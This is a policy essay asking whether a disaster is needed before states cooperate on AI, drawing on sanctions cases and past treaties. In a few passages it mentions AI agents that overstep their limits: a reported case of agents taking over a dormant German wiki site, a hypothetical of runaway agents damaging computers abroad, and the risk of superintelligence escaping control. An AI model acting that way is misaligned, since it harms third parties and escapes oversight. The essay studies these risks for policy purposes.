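Companies' control of information leaves governments short of evidence at home and also makes it hard for them to keep promises to one another. Companies decide what to build, how quickly, and when to release it. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 with £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than major companies spend in a week. Regulators without the computers or specialists to test a model themselves have to rely on what its developer chooses to show them. Chesterman points out that in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members committed to making their digital laws comply with international human rights law but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights.

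This barrier is partly a choice. Chesterman observes that American export controls have limited other countries' access to advanced chips, so at least one government can constrain the industry when it wants to. Governments could spend more on testing, and legislatures could require companies to open their records, but they have mostly decided that growth matters more.

The last barrier is disagreement over facts. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that falling trust in media and scientific institutions, together with the immature science of how AI models work, leaves governments without a shared way of settling what a system can do or whether anyone has broken a rule. In the model, when every state is needed, a joint response depends on the least worried government. Suppose four of the five states put the chance of disaster at 10% and the fifth puts it at 1%. The fifth expects to lose only 1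 from the danger and would have to give up 2 to remove it, so it stays out even if it is sure that the others will join.

A disaster would probably raise the least worried government's estimate of the risk, which is the best argument that one would help. It would do much less to remove the other barriers. China would still have model weights that it did not want foreigners to see, the UN would have no more engineers, and rival governments could blame each other for what had happened. These barriers also don't show that only a disaster could produce an agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues make a good case that better summits and statements of principle won't be enough, but they do not compare a disaster with other shocks to the present balance, such as a change of government or a public demonstration of a dangerous capability.

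### Consensus rules and the veto

In the model, the danger itself required every state to join. International bodies often require this through their procedures, even when a smaller group could do most of what is needed.

The recent talks on autonomous weapons, for example, take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and whose members decide by consensus. Any member can block an agreement, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* explains, so any deal is likely to reflect what the least willing will accept. Even if each of the 128 governments had a 99% chance of accepting a text, and each decided independently, all of them would accept it only about 28% of the time.

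These weapons have been on the convention's agenda since 2014. In October 2026, a UN General Assembly committee approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. General Assembly resolutions pass by vote, but they do not bind the convention's members. When those members met in Geneva the following month, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations. The conference instead agreed that a group of experts should "elaborate" an instrument over two years and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. According to WFTV, campaigners blamed mainly Russia, but also the United States, for the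 weaker wording.

The consensus procedure is only part of the cause. Chesterman observes that the more able states are to deploy such weapons, the less willing they have tended to be to accept even non-binding commitments. Consensus keeps the main military powers in the talks but lets them limit what is agreed. Countries that want a treaty could leave the convention and write one among themselves by majority vote, but it would bind only those that joined, and the main military powers would probably stay away.

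The UN Security Council can impose obligations on all 193 UN member states, which makes it potentially the fastest route to a binding response. But China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto any non-procedural decision, and one of them might be the government with the most to hide after an AI accident. The leading AI companies are overwhelmingly American or Chinese, so a binding measure against one of them would usually need its own government at least to abstain. Permanent members can also shield their allies, and a likely veto may keep a proposal from reaching a vote.

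### Could fear of losing control be enough?

Several writers argue that the United States and China have reason to cooperate before any disaster, because both would lose if an AI system escaped human control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts that a country could lose the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or provoke a war that turned nuclear, but considers a loss of human control potentially far worse than either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

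*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence is so dangerous that the race to build it is better described as a trust dilemma than as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so an agreement to stop will not hold unless someone enforces it. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. The trust dilemma has the same two equilibria as the model above, with both countries cooperating or both racing.

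One of its examples shows how much depends on trust. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control and causing a catastrophe, while holding back carries a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which the United States considers equally bad. If avoiding those outcomes is all that matters, racing looks safer. If the United States came to think that the chance of China going ahead was only 5%, holding back would be safer, even though the technology would be just as dangerous.

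If both governments saw the danger this way, they would not need a disaster to make cooperation worthwhile. This is a serious objection to the claim that a disaster is necessary, and it fits the evidence from the laboratory groups that cooperated without having suffered any loss. But the argument shows only that cooperation would be stable once both sides trusted each other, not how two countries that are already racing could stop. It also depends on what leaders believe. A government may still prefer to race if it puts the chance of losing control at 1% instead of 10%, or if it expects to be the only side able to keep control.

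Chesterman takes the opposing position, writing that major change in global institutions "requires crisis", though he allows that the Montreal Protocol shows states can sometimes move quickly. He also describes a case that partly supports the optimists. In 2026, Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview model, whose capabilities raised concern about cybersecurity. In response, the Trump administration, which had been trying to reduce regulation, arranged for the government to examine the most advanced models before their release. But the scheme was voluntary and confined to one country, and the administration classified the testing process. Secret results may persuade the US government that the danger is real, but they give China little reason to expect American restraint.

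## What has it taken for states to impose sanctions together?

Sanctions are a hard test of governments' ability to act together. A country that stops its companies trading with an offender loses business, and may achieve nothing if its neighbours keep trading. European governments have still imposed joint penalties on foreign officials and companies several times since 2014. They took 12 days to act after an airliner was destroyed, but more than three years after a cyberattack that did about $10 billion of damage.

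### Russia and flight MH17, 2014

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014 and then backed armed separatists in eastern Ukraine. The European Union, then with 28 members, had planned its sanctions in phases. Phase two was travel bans and asset freezes on named people and organisations. The first list, on 17 March, had 21 names, according to the German government, and The Moscow Times (2014) put the total at 87 people and 20 organisations by late July. Phase three would restrict trade and finance for whole sectors of the Russian economy. Leaders had given only ambiguous answers when asked what would trigger it, according to The Irish Times' *EU gets tougher with sanctions on Russia*.

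They had reasons to hesitate. Germany exported more to Russia than any other European country did, and Germany and Italy were Europe's biggest consumers of Russian gas.

On 16 July, the day before the crash, the European Council (2014), where the heads of government meet, found too little progress on the steps towards peace it had requested in June. The leaders agreed to extend the asset freezes to organisations that helped destabilise Ukraine, with the first list due by the end of July. They asked the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, to stop signing new deals in Russia. They also noted that officials had been preparing more measures since March "so that further steps can be taken without delay".

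The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, called this the end of level two and the beginning of level three, according to Agence Europe's *EU to strengthen sanctions against Russia* (2014). But the United States went much further the same day, adding large Russian banks and energy companies to its sanctions. *Downing Flight MH17*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, called the difference in resolve striking.

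On 17 July a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over separatist territory and killed all 298 people on board, almost 200 of them Dutch. The EU's foreign ministers met five days later. The Council of the European Union's *3330th Council meeting* (2014), the official record, shows that they sped up work on the lists agreed on 16 July and gave officials two days to present options on finance, arms and sensitive technology. Even then, the ministers did not commit to phase three, but threatened to introduce it if they did not get full cooperation on a set of demands, including safe access to the crash site and an end to the flow of weapons across the Russian border.

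The EU agreed on the phase three package on 29 July. It limited Russian state banks' access to European capital markets, banned the arms trade, and restricted exports of military and oil technology. The governments formally adopted the measures on 31 July, and the measures took effect the next day, as L24 reported.

### Did the crash cause the sanctions?

Several governments changed their positions after the crash. The Dutch had been among the most cautious EU members, and The World (2014) reported that their move towards the tougher camp "tipped the balance". The Moscow Times (2014) reported that on 28 July the German government spoke of "a completely new situation" that made tougher sanctions necessary, and that Germany's main business lobby agreed. Italy's foreign minister, who had been criticised for visiting Moscow earlier that month, began calling for more sanctions. Malaysiakini quoted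 a source in Berlin who complained that the deadline set on 16 July was now too slow. Beauregard concludes in *International Emotional Resonance* that the emotional effect of such events on policymakers was the decisive factor in bringing the United States and the EU together at the end of July, though it was neither the only cause nor an independent one.

There is also good evidence that the EU was already heading towards tougher sanctions. Officials had spent four months on the options, and leaders had agreed to go further the day before the deaths on MH17. The 29 July statement by the presidents of the European Council (2014) and the European Commission supports both views, presenting the package both as a response to the leaders' directions of 16 July and as an urgent answer to the killing of almost 300 civilians.

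Sjursen and Rosén (2017), in *Arguing Sanctions*, find instead that European governments agreed because they all saw a fundamental breach of the Ukrainians' right to decide their own future, not because of security fears or a habit of sticking together. This could well explain why countries with so much trade to lose were willing to punish Russia at all. But the breach dated from March, so it can't easily explain why phase three came at the end of July.

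On 16 July, EU leaders set a deadline for adding names to the sanctions list, but no date or trigger for restricting whole sectors. Thirteen days later the EU had restricted several. The crash probably determined the timing, and perhaps also how far the measures went, while the work done since March made it possible to act so quickly. The EU might have reached phase three without the crash, since Russia kept arming the separatists, but nothing in the leaders' conclusions suggests that it would have done so that month.

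The American measures of 16 July complicate any claim that a disaster was necessary, because the United States acted before the crash on the same facts that other governments had. LSE's *The EU requires a more coherent strategy on future sanctions against Russia* points out that the United States was less exposed to the Russian economy and so found sanctions easier. In terms of the model of joining, the crash mattered most to governments whose cost c was high, because it made staying out politically damaging too.

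The EU also did not have to prove who had fired the missile, because it justified its sanctions by the annexation and by Russia's support for the separatists. Its members no longer disputed either, though its foreign ministers were still calling for an independent investigation of the missile attack on 22 July. An event can therefore speed up punishment for a wrong that governments have already established, even before they have settled what caused the event.

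### The Salisbury expulsions, 2018

On 4 March 2018, attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter Yulia with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. The attack seriously injured three people, but nobody had died by the time other countries responded. A British woman died that July after coming into contact with the same poison.

Britain's prime minister, Theresa May, told parliament that the Russian state was responsible and expelled 23 diplomats whom Britain believed to be intelligence officers. Chatham House notes that this was several times as many as Britain had expelled in 2007 over the murder in London of Alexander Litvinenko, another former Russian officer. Britain responded far more strongly in 2018 even though the Skripals survived.

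Britain's allies announced their own expulsions on 26 March, 22 days after the attack. *UK's Western allies expel many Russian diplomats over Skripal attack* (Sandford, 2018) described this as a common response. May counted 18 countries that day, 14 of them in the EU, according to Dawn, and more joined over the next few days. *British Police Say Skripals Probably Poisoned At Home* gives a total of more than 150 Russians expelled by 28 countries, including Britain. Other counts are a little lower, depending on the date and whether they include Britain.

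The United States expelled 60 of these people and Britain 23, by DW's figures, so the other countries expelled an average of only two or three each. Russia could expel a similar number in return, but no country had to give up any trade. The NZ Herald reported that Hungary and Italy, which usually favoured friendly relations with Russia, also took part.

Britain persuaded its allies partly by showing them secret evidence. A senior official said the government had shared "unprecedented levels" of intelligence, according to The Times of Israel's *Britain shared ‘unprecedented’ intelligence over spy attack* (2018). The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that EU diplomats found the British briefings "extremely convincing", including the parts the public never saw. Russia denied involvement and suggested British intelligence might have carried out the attack, but the allies acted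 without waiting for Russia to accept the finding or for a court to test it.

The procedure also helped, because any government can expel a diplomat under its existing powers, without a new law or a unanimous vote. Only half of the EU's members acted on the first day, and the other half could not stop them. Expelling two intelligence officers also does some good even if no other country follows, unlike a trade ban, which the target can evade by buying from someone else. A government could therefore join without being very confident that others would.

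### WannaCry, NotPetya and the EU's cyber sanctions

WannaCry, the ransomware attack of May 2017, caused about $4 billion in damage and forced British hospitals to cancel more than 19,000 treatments, according to *Attribution* (2021), a study by the Berlin research institute SWP. NotPetya followed on 27 June. The attackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian tax software, and it spread to about 49,000 systems in 65 countries. It looked like ransomware, but it permanently destroyed data. The Danish shipping company Maersk and the freight company TNT Express each lost more than $300 million.

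The EU imposed its first cyber sanctions on 30 July 2020, 1,129 days after the NotPetya attack. They were travel bans and asset freezes on six people and three organisations from Russia, China and North Korea (Associated Press, 2020). Some were responses to the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks.

Part of that time went on attribution. RUSI's *The EU Tiptoes into Cyber Sanctions Regimes* explains that sanctions don't require a criminal conviction, but that a government still has to say who was responsible to justify them. SWP describes three kinds of attribution. Technical attribution compares the malicious code and the servers behind it with those from earlier attacks. Legal attribution uses evidence that could stand up in court to connect the attack to people or organisations. Political attribution is a government's decision to name the culprit, privately or publicly.

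Investigators can easily blame the wrong attacker, since attackers copy one another's tools and plant false clues. After hackers disabled the French broadcaster TV5 Monde in 2015, investigators at first blamed the Islamic State. In February 2018, almost eight months after the NotPetya attack, the United States, Britain and their three closest intelligence partners publicly blamed the Russian government for it. Denmark, Latvia, Sweden and Finland supported them.

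The EU could not simply adopt that conclusion. Each member state decides for itself whom to blame, and the few that have the skills to investigate are reluctant to share intelligence that might expose their sources. People on an EU sanctions list can also challenge their listing before the European Court of Justice, where secret evidence is of limited use, whereas a government that expels a diplomat seldom has to defend its reasons in court.

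The EU also had no legal basis for cyber sanctions until 17 May 2019, 15 months after the attribution of NotPetya. Its members had agreed in principle in June 2017 to respond jointly to serious cyberattacks, and they condemned WannaCry and NotPetya in April 2018. Once they had the legal basis, they took another 14 months to use it. The EU therefore did not act quickly even when it had both a legal tool and political attribution by close allies. SWP blames much of the delay on slow coordination and on the rule that every member must agree, and recommends allowing cyber sanctions by a qualified majority.

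A failed attack from 2018 helps to separate these causes. In April that year, Dutch officers caught four Russian agents in The Hague with a car full of equipment for hacking the wireless network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which was analysing the Salisbury poison. On 4 October, the Dutch government published unusually detailed evidence, including the agents' travel receipts and phone records, so attribution was about as easy as it ever gets. The EU still took almost 22 months from that day to impose sanctions, and for more than seven of those months it had no legal basis to do so. It imposed them in the same batch as those for WannaCry and NotPetya.

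The EU moved faster once it had used the law. In May 2020, after German investigators had finished their work on a 2015 hack of the German parliament, Merkel announced that there was "hard evidence" of Russian involvement. EU sanctions followed in October, about five months after her announcement and more than five years after the attack.

In the OPCW case, the EU punished a near miss, since the agents never broke into the network. However, it used a law that it had created under pressure from two attacks that had done great damage. A disaster may therefore help governments pass laws that they can later use against failed attempts.

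It is unclear whether these sanctions achieved much. According to SWP, the Russian officers were already under the same travel bans and asset freezes through another EU programme, so listing them again had no effect. The penalties also bore little relation to the damage, as the EU imposed the same kinds of measures for NotPetya and for Cloud Hopper, an ordinary industrial espionage campaign.

### What the cases have in common

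| Case | Deaths before joint action | Visibility | Attribution | Tools ready | Days from event to joint action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight MH17, 2014 | 298 | Very high | Cause of the crash still under investigation, but EU governments agreed on Russia's role in Ukraine | Options in preparation since March | 12 to agreement, 14 to adoption |
| Salisbury, 2018 | None | High | Britain named Russia within two weeks and briefed its allies | Every government could already expel diplomats | 22 |
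| NotPetya, 2017 | None confirmed | High for the companies affected, but little for the public to see | Allies named Russia after almost 8 months | No legal basis until May 2019 | 1,129 |
| Attempted OPCW hack, 2018 | None | Low until the Dutch published their evidence | Dutch officers caught the agents on the spot | No legal basis until May 2019 | 839 |

The number of deaths does not explain the differences in speed very well. Nobody had died when 28 countries expelled Russians over Salisbury, yet they took only ten days longer than the EU did after 298 deaths. The fighting in eastern Ukraine had also killed many civilians before July 2014 without leading to phase three sanctions. A clearer difference between the fast and slow cases is whether governments had a usable tool, and sharing evidence early helped in Salisbury. Four cases are too few to show how much each factor mattered, especially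 since most of them involve the same offender and the same group of governments.

Deaths may matter more when the response is expensive. Governments froze the assets of a few Russians after the annexation of Crimea without waiting for a disaster, and expelling diplomats also cost them little. They imposed sanctions that cost their own economies billions of euros only after MH17 was shot down. This is a single case, but there is a plausible political reason for it. Ministers can defend inexpensive measures on principle, but sanctions that close factories at home are easier to defend when voters have just seen their fellow citizens killed.

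In all four cases, governments were also responding to something someone had already done. Sanctions can therefore provide evidence of how quickly states punish a wrong, but they provide little evidence of whether states will restrain themselves to avoid a future danger.

### Would sanctions suit AI incidents?

The answer depends on what caused the incident. Wilkinson and colleagues sort causes into the three categories from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*: malicious use, malfunction, and systemic risks (those that arise from society's dependence on AI).

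Sanctions suit malicious use by a hostile state or its agents. The EU's cyber law covers unauthorised access to computer systems from outside the Union when the effect is significant, apparently regardless of whether the attacker used an AI model or wrote the code by hand. If a foreign intelligence service used AI to shut down European hospitals, the EU would have the legal tool it lacked in 2017. It would still need proof of who was responsible and the agreement of every member state.

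At least one government has imposed sanctions over a harmful use of AI. In December 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned a Moscow organisation that it accused of using generative AI to spread disinformation about the American election. The Treasury was punishing election interference in which AI was one of the methods, which is very different from punishing a state or company because its AI system malfunctioned. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok over sexualised images, but restricting a product in their own markets is not a sanction in the usual sense either. Governments often discuss sanctions in private, so one may have proposed them over an AI accident without this becoming public.

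Malfunctions fit much less well. Suppose an American company loses control of its AI agents and they damage computers in Germany. This is plausible, since OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki site in 2026. The access would be unauthorised and come from outside the EU. But according to SWP, the EU must show malicious intent before it imposes cyber sanctions, and the company would not have intended the damage. The company might have been reckless, but deciding that requires judging what precautions a careful developer would have taken, and governments have not agreed on what those are.

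Sanctioning an AI company would also hurt customers who had no part in the incident. EU asset freezes forbid anyone in the Union from making funds available to those on the list. If the EU listed a major AI company, European hospitals and businesses that used its models could no longer pay for them. All of the targets in the table were Russian, and the other governments could do without the diplomats they expelled more easily than they could do without the models and chips they buy from the United States. European governments would probably prefer fines or new safety conditions to sanctions against an ally's company.

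A systemic failure may leave nobody to punish. If several AI providers failed at once and took down banks and food distribution, the cause might be that thousands of organisations had each reasonably chosen the same few suppliers. Governments would need to restore services, and a sanctions list would not help them do that.

Evidence would be harder to share, too. Britain could brief its allies on Salisbury because its own agencies had gathered the intelligence. After an AI accident, the developer would hold most of the evidence, possibly in another country. The threat of sanctions would give the company another reason to hold it back, and its government might help it do so. Other countries could then wait longer for information they need to protect themselves.

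Some of these lessons apply to AI incidents. Governments could agree in advance what evidence they would need and which measures they would use, so they would not have to write the law after an attack. They could let willing states act first, as they did after the Salisbury poisoning, or remove the need for a new vote, as the UN did when it arranged for sanctions on Iran to return automatically.

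Sanctions might also help protect an investigation. On 22 July 2014, five days after MH17 and before anyone had established exactly what had happened, EU ministers threatened sanctions unless investigators got access to the site. States could do something similar after an AI accident, punishing a government for hiding evidence or blocking an inquiry and leaving the accident itself to regulators. This would give even a careless government a reason to cooperate. It would work less well against the United States or China, which many governments could not afford to sanction.

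## When have disasters led to international agreements, and when have they not?

International agreements are a closer precedent for rules on AI than sanctions are, because they limit what their own members may do in future rather than punish another government for something it has already done. In well-known cases, governments have reached an agreement without a disaster or failed to reach one after a disaster.

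The table sorts 16 cases, with near misses in the bottom row.

| | Agreement | No agreement, or a weak or late one |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | Chernobyl (1986), the September 11 attacks (2001), SARS (2003), the financial crisis (2007–08) | Three Mile Island (1979), Fukushima (2011), Ebola in West Africa (2014), COVID-19 |
| No disaster | Antarctic Treaty (1959), Moscow–Washington hotline (1963), Outer Space Treaty (1967), Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972), Montreal Protocol (1987), ban on blinding lasers (1995), Kigali Amendment (2016) | Autonomous weapons (under discussion since 2014) |

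### Disasters that led to agreements

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected abnormal radiation, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed it. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, 94 governments meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna adopted two conventions by consensus. One requires a state to warn others about a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the other sets terms for emergency help. Fifty countries signed at once, including the United States and the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). The warning convention took effect a month later and has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear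 Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

The negotiators based the warning convention on voluntary guidelines for reporting accidents, which the IAEA had published in 1984 and the Soviet Union had helped to draft. The preamble to the assistance convention also mentions the agency's work on guidelines for mutual aid (IAEA, 2019). Moscow had not reported Chernobyl promptly despite the reporting guidelines. When reporters asked what difference the new convention would have made in April, the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

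The Option Space, an AI policy newsletter, argues that the conventions would probably have taken far longer without the IAEA. The Soviet Union might have refused to attend a conference called by Western governments, and those governments might not have trusted one called by the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union was already a member of the IAEA, and both sides trusted the agency's experts. Among the alternatives, the OECD did not include the Soviet Union, the UN General Assembly lacked nuclear expertise, and a veto could have blocked action in the Security Council.

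Governments agreed on the conventions quickly, partly because the conventions required little of them. A state has to give a warning only if radiation is likely to cross a border and matter to another country's safety, and it can insist that other governments keep the details confidential. The Netherlands wanted states to report any accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant, and other governments wanted to include accidents with nuclear weapons. The conference passed these proposals to the IAEA's board for later discussion. Blix called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today". Western Europeans had lost hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly in contaminated food, but the Soviet Union refused to consider compensation. Governments did not adopt a binding convention on reactor safety until 1994.

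The Security Council moved even faster after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Seventeen days later, it ordered every UN member to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. It could also borrow from a convention on terrorist financing that the General Assembly had adopted in 1999. Only four states had ratified the convention before the attacks, but within seven months enough had ratified it to bring it into force.

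After the financial crisis, central bankers and regulators agreed in 2010 on the Basel III standards, which made banks hold more capital against losses. Wilkinson and colleagues also describe a scoring system for the largest banks, in which a score above a set threshold automatically brings closer supervision and higher capital requirements. Basel III is not a treaty, and each government has to write it into its own law. If only treaties counted, the crisis would move to the right-hand column of the table, even though Basel III probably cost banks far more than the Chernobyl conventions cost reactor operators. Poorer countries also suffered from the crisis but had little say in the new rules.

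SARS, a respiratory disease that spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003, killed fewer than 800 people. Two years later, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed on a thorough revision of the International Health Regulations, which gave WHO more authority and set stricter duties to report outbreaks. Members had asked for the revision in 1995, but work moved slowly until SARS. The regulations are binding on almost every country, though The Option Space treats the revision as a change within an existing framework rather than a new binding treaty.

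### Disasters that changed little between states

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, released very little radiation and caused no immediate deaths, so it could reasonably go in the bottom row of the table as a near miss. It was still a huge event for the public. About 140,000 people left the area, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and its cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier. The US government sent its reports to many countries, and France and the Netherlands sent observers, but no government pressed for a treaty. The Option Space explains that the accident exposed failures the United States could correct through its own regulator, and that no fallout reached other countries to reveal a gap in international law.

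The Three Mile Island accident did make later cooperation easier. In December 1979, the American nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which power companies inspected and rated one another's plants. After Chernobyl, the industry used it as the model for a worldwide association. In 1982, the IAEA began sending teams to review plant safety at the host country's request. An accident that leads to no agreement may therefore still help countries reach one later, although this effect is much easier to trace afterwards than to predict.

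The lack of a binding agreement after the 2011 Fukushima accident is harder to explain, because the accident received the same maximum rating on the international scale as Chernobyl and the IAEA already existed. The Diplomatic Courier reported that French President Nicolas Sarkozy, who chaired the G8 that year, pressed for deep reforms of the international safety framework. But the IAEA's members adopted only a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed amending the 1994 safety convention to make older reactors meet newer standards too. The United States and others objected, and in 2015 the parties settled for a declaration with no legal force.

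One reason may be that governments had already filled the most obvious gaps after Chernobyl. Duties to warn neighbours and arrangements for emergency aid were in place by 2011. The remaining measures were more expensive, because stricter standards for existing reactors could force owners to rebuild or close them.

Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa from 2014, over ten times as many as SARS had. The Security Council declared the outbreak a threat to international peace, and the UN created its first emergency health mission. This coordinated response did not lead to a new binding agreement. Nearly all the deaths were in three poor countries, while SARS had reached Hong Kong, Singapore and Toronto. Wealthy governments' sense of their own exposure probably explains the different outcomes, since the severity of the outbreaks does not.

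### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members decided in December 2021, as the Omicron variant was spreading, to negotiate a new agreement on pandemics. They adopted it by consensus on 20 May 2025. The day before, 124 countries had voted for it, none had voted against it, and 11 had abstained, including Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Russia, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The United States was absent (UN Geneva, 2025).

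The agreement still has no legal force. It sets out principles for a system under which countries would share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and receive some of the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Health Policy Watch explains that negotiators deliberately left the details for later talks. Countries cannot sign the agreement until WHO's assembly adopts an annex with those details, and 60 of them must then ratify it, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*.

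The assembly had hoped to consider the annex in May 2026. The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a text, though members claimed "significant progress", according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). More rounds will follow in January, February and March. The new target is May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Even if members meet it, countries will have a text they can sign only after more than seven years from the start of the emergency.

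Negotiators of the pandemic annex disagree over the terms for sharing pathogens and the benefits from their use, according to *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026). African governments insist that the two must carry equal weight. Under their proposal, samples and data would stay in the country or region they came from, and manufacturers would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before using them. Other negotiators argue that companies may be able to get the genetic sequences elsewhere. Indonesia, speaking for a group of countries, said no country wanted its response to the next pandemic "to depend on charity".

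Poorer countries have good reason to want contracts. During the pandemic, rich countries bought most of the early vaccine supply, and COVAX, the scheme for distributing doses fairly, fell short of its goals. In terms of the earlier model of joining, COVID-19 raised governments' estimates of the danger but lowered their confidence in one another.

The Covid-19 pandemic led to one binding change. WHO's members amended the existing International Health Regulations in 2024, and the amendments took effect for most of them in September 2025. They finished these amendments well before they could complete a new pandemic agreement, which they were also negotiating through WHO in response to Covid-19.

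### Near misses that led to agreements

In October 1962, the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, and in August they joined Britain in a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

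People had suggested a direct line before the crisis, and the three governments had been negotiating a ban on nuclear tests since 1958. The Option Space suggests that both measures helped lay the basis for the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and the 1972 limits on American and Soviet missiles. This is plausible for the test ban, but the later the agreement, the more other events could explain it.

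A series of smaller scares led to the Incidents at Sea Agreement. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often manoeuvred dangerously close to each other and sometimes collided, while aircraft flew low over the other side's ships. In 1968 a Soviet bomber passed an American aircraft carrier and then crashed into the sea, killing the bomber's crew. The United States proposed talks that year, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and the two navies had an agreement by May 1972. It required captains to keep clear of one another and not to simulate attacks, and it set up annual meetings to review what had gone wrong.

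No single collision seems to have forced the governments to act. Both navies had evidence of a recurring danger, and neither had to give up any ships. In both cases only two governments had to agree, so each had to guess the intentions of only one other government.

### Agreements with no dramatic event

Twelve countries, seven of which claimed parts of Antarctica, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. It banned military bases and nuclear explosions there and let members inspect one another's stations. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before either superpower had stationed any there. An American nuclear test in space had given some warning by damaging several satellites in 1962, but nobody had suffered an attack from orbit.

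Governments banned blinding lasers in October 1995, before any army had used them widely. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross had campaigned on the issue for years, and the United States dropped its opposition shortly before the agreement. The ban covers lasers designed to blind people permanently but still allows armies to use lasers for measuring distances and guiding weapons.

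These three agreements show that states sometimes accept binding limits without a disaster. They are weaker evidence that states will accept limits on something they badly want, because Antarctica had little military value, weapons in orbit were expensive and inaccurate, and armies had other ways to disable soldiers. The nuclear bans also relied on memories of an earlier disaster, since people in 1959 already knew from Hiroshima and Nagasaki what a nuclear weapon could do. But if any earlier disaster can count, the claim that one is necessary becomes almost impossible to test.

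The ban on blinding lasers is an especially useful comparison because it belongs to the same convention under which governments are discussing autonomous weapons. The convention's consensus rule did not prevent agreement in 1995, so it can't fully explain the lack of one now. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding instrument on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026, Anews reports, but members have so far agreed only to develop an instrument that may not be binding. The main military powers expect these weapons to be very useful, and autonomy is much harder to define than a laser built to blind.

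Landmines don't fit neatly into the table because they had killed and maimed civilians for decades without any single event that could count as the disaster. After talks under the weapons convention produced only a partial agreement, governments negotiated the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty outside that forum in 14 months. The treaty shows that slow, familiar harm can also lead to a ban and that negotiations in a new forum can be quick, but the United States, Russia and China did not join.

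### How much did the ozone hole matter?

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but the industry resisted broader limits. International talks began in 1982 under the UN Environment Programme. In March 1985 they led to the Vienna Convention, which committed governments to cooperate on research without requiring them to cut CFCs.

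Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over one of their Antarctic stations had fallen by about 40% since the mid-1970s. In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999.

The Option Space describes the ozone hole as a warning shot that created the political urgency for a deal. The political scientist Karen Litfin argued that negotiators left the hole out of their formal calculations, but that it made them take the possibility of sudden and unexpected damage more seriously. The timing supports the idea that the hole mattered, since governments could not agree on any cuts in March 1985 but agreed on large ones 30 months later.

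Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, disagreed. He said that the negotiators had set the hole aside because nobody knew what caused it, and that they had acted on theory and computer models of gradual ozone loss. Aircraft were still collecting the evidence that linked the hole to CFCs when the Montreal conference met, and scientists released their first findings two weeks after it ended. Before the discovery became public, the governments in Vienna had also asked for talks on a protocol to continue, with the aim of adopting one in 1987.

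DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, also came out in favour of international limits in 1986. The Option Space says that DuPont had already developed profitable alternatives, but this goes too far, because replacements for the main CFCs in refrigerators were still years from the market. Rules that applied everywhere would give DuPont a reason to develop these replacements and would stop foreign competitors from undercutting them with cheaper CFCs.

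Governments would probably have agreed on a protocol in about 1987 without the ozone hole, though perhaps a weaker one. The hole's effect on later decisions is clearer. In March 1988, after an international panel linked the hole to CFCs, DuPont promised to stop making them. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000 and created a fund to help poorer countries comply. The Option Space lists this fund among the tools that made the 1987 deal possible, but the fund did not exist then.

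When governments agreed to costly cuts in CFCs under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, nobody could point to a person whom the ozone hole had injured. The protocol is therefore evidence against the claim that a disaster is necessary, even if the hole was decisive in securing agreement. It is stronger evidence than the laser ban because CFCs were valuable products.

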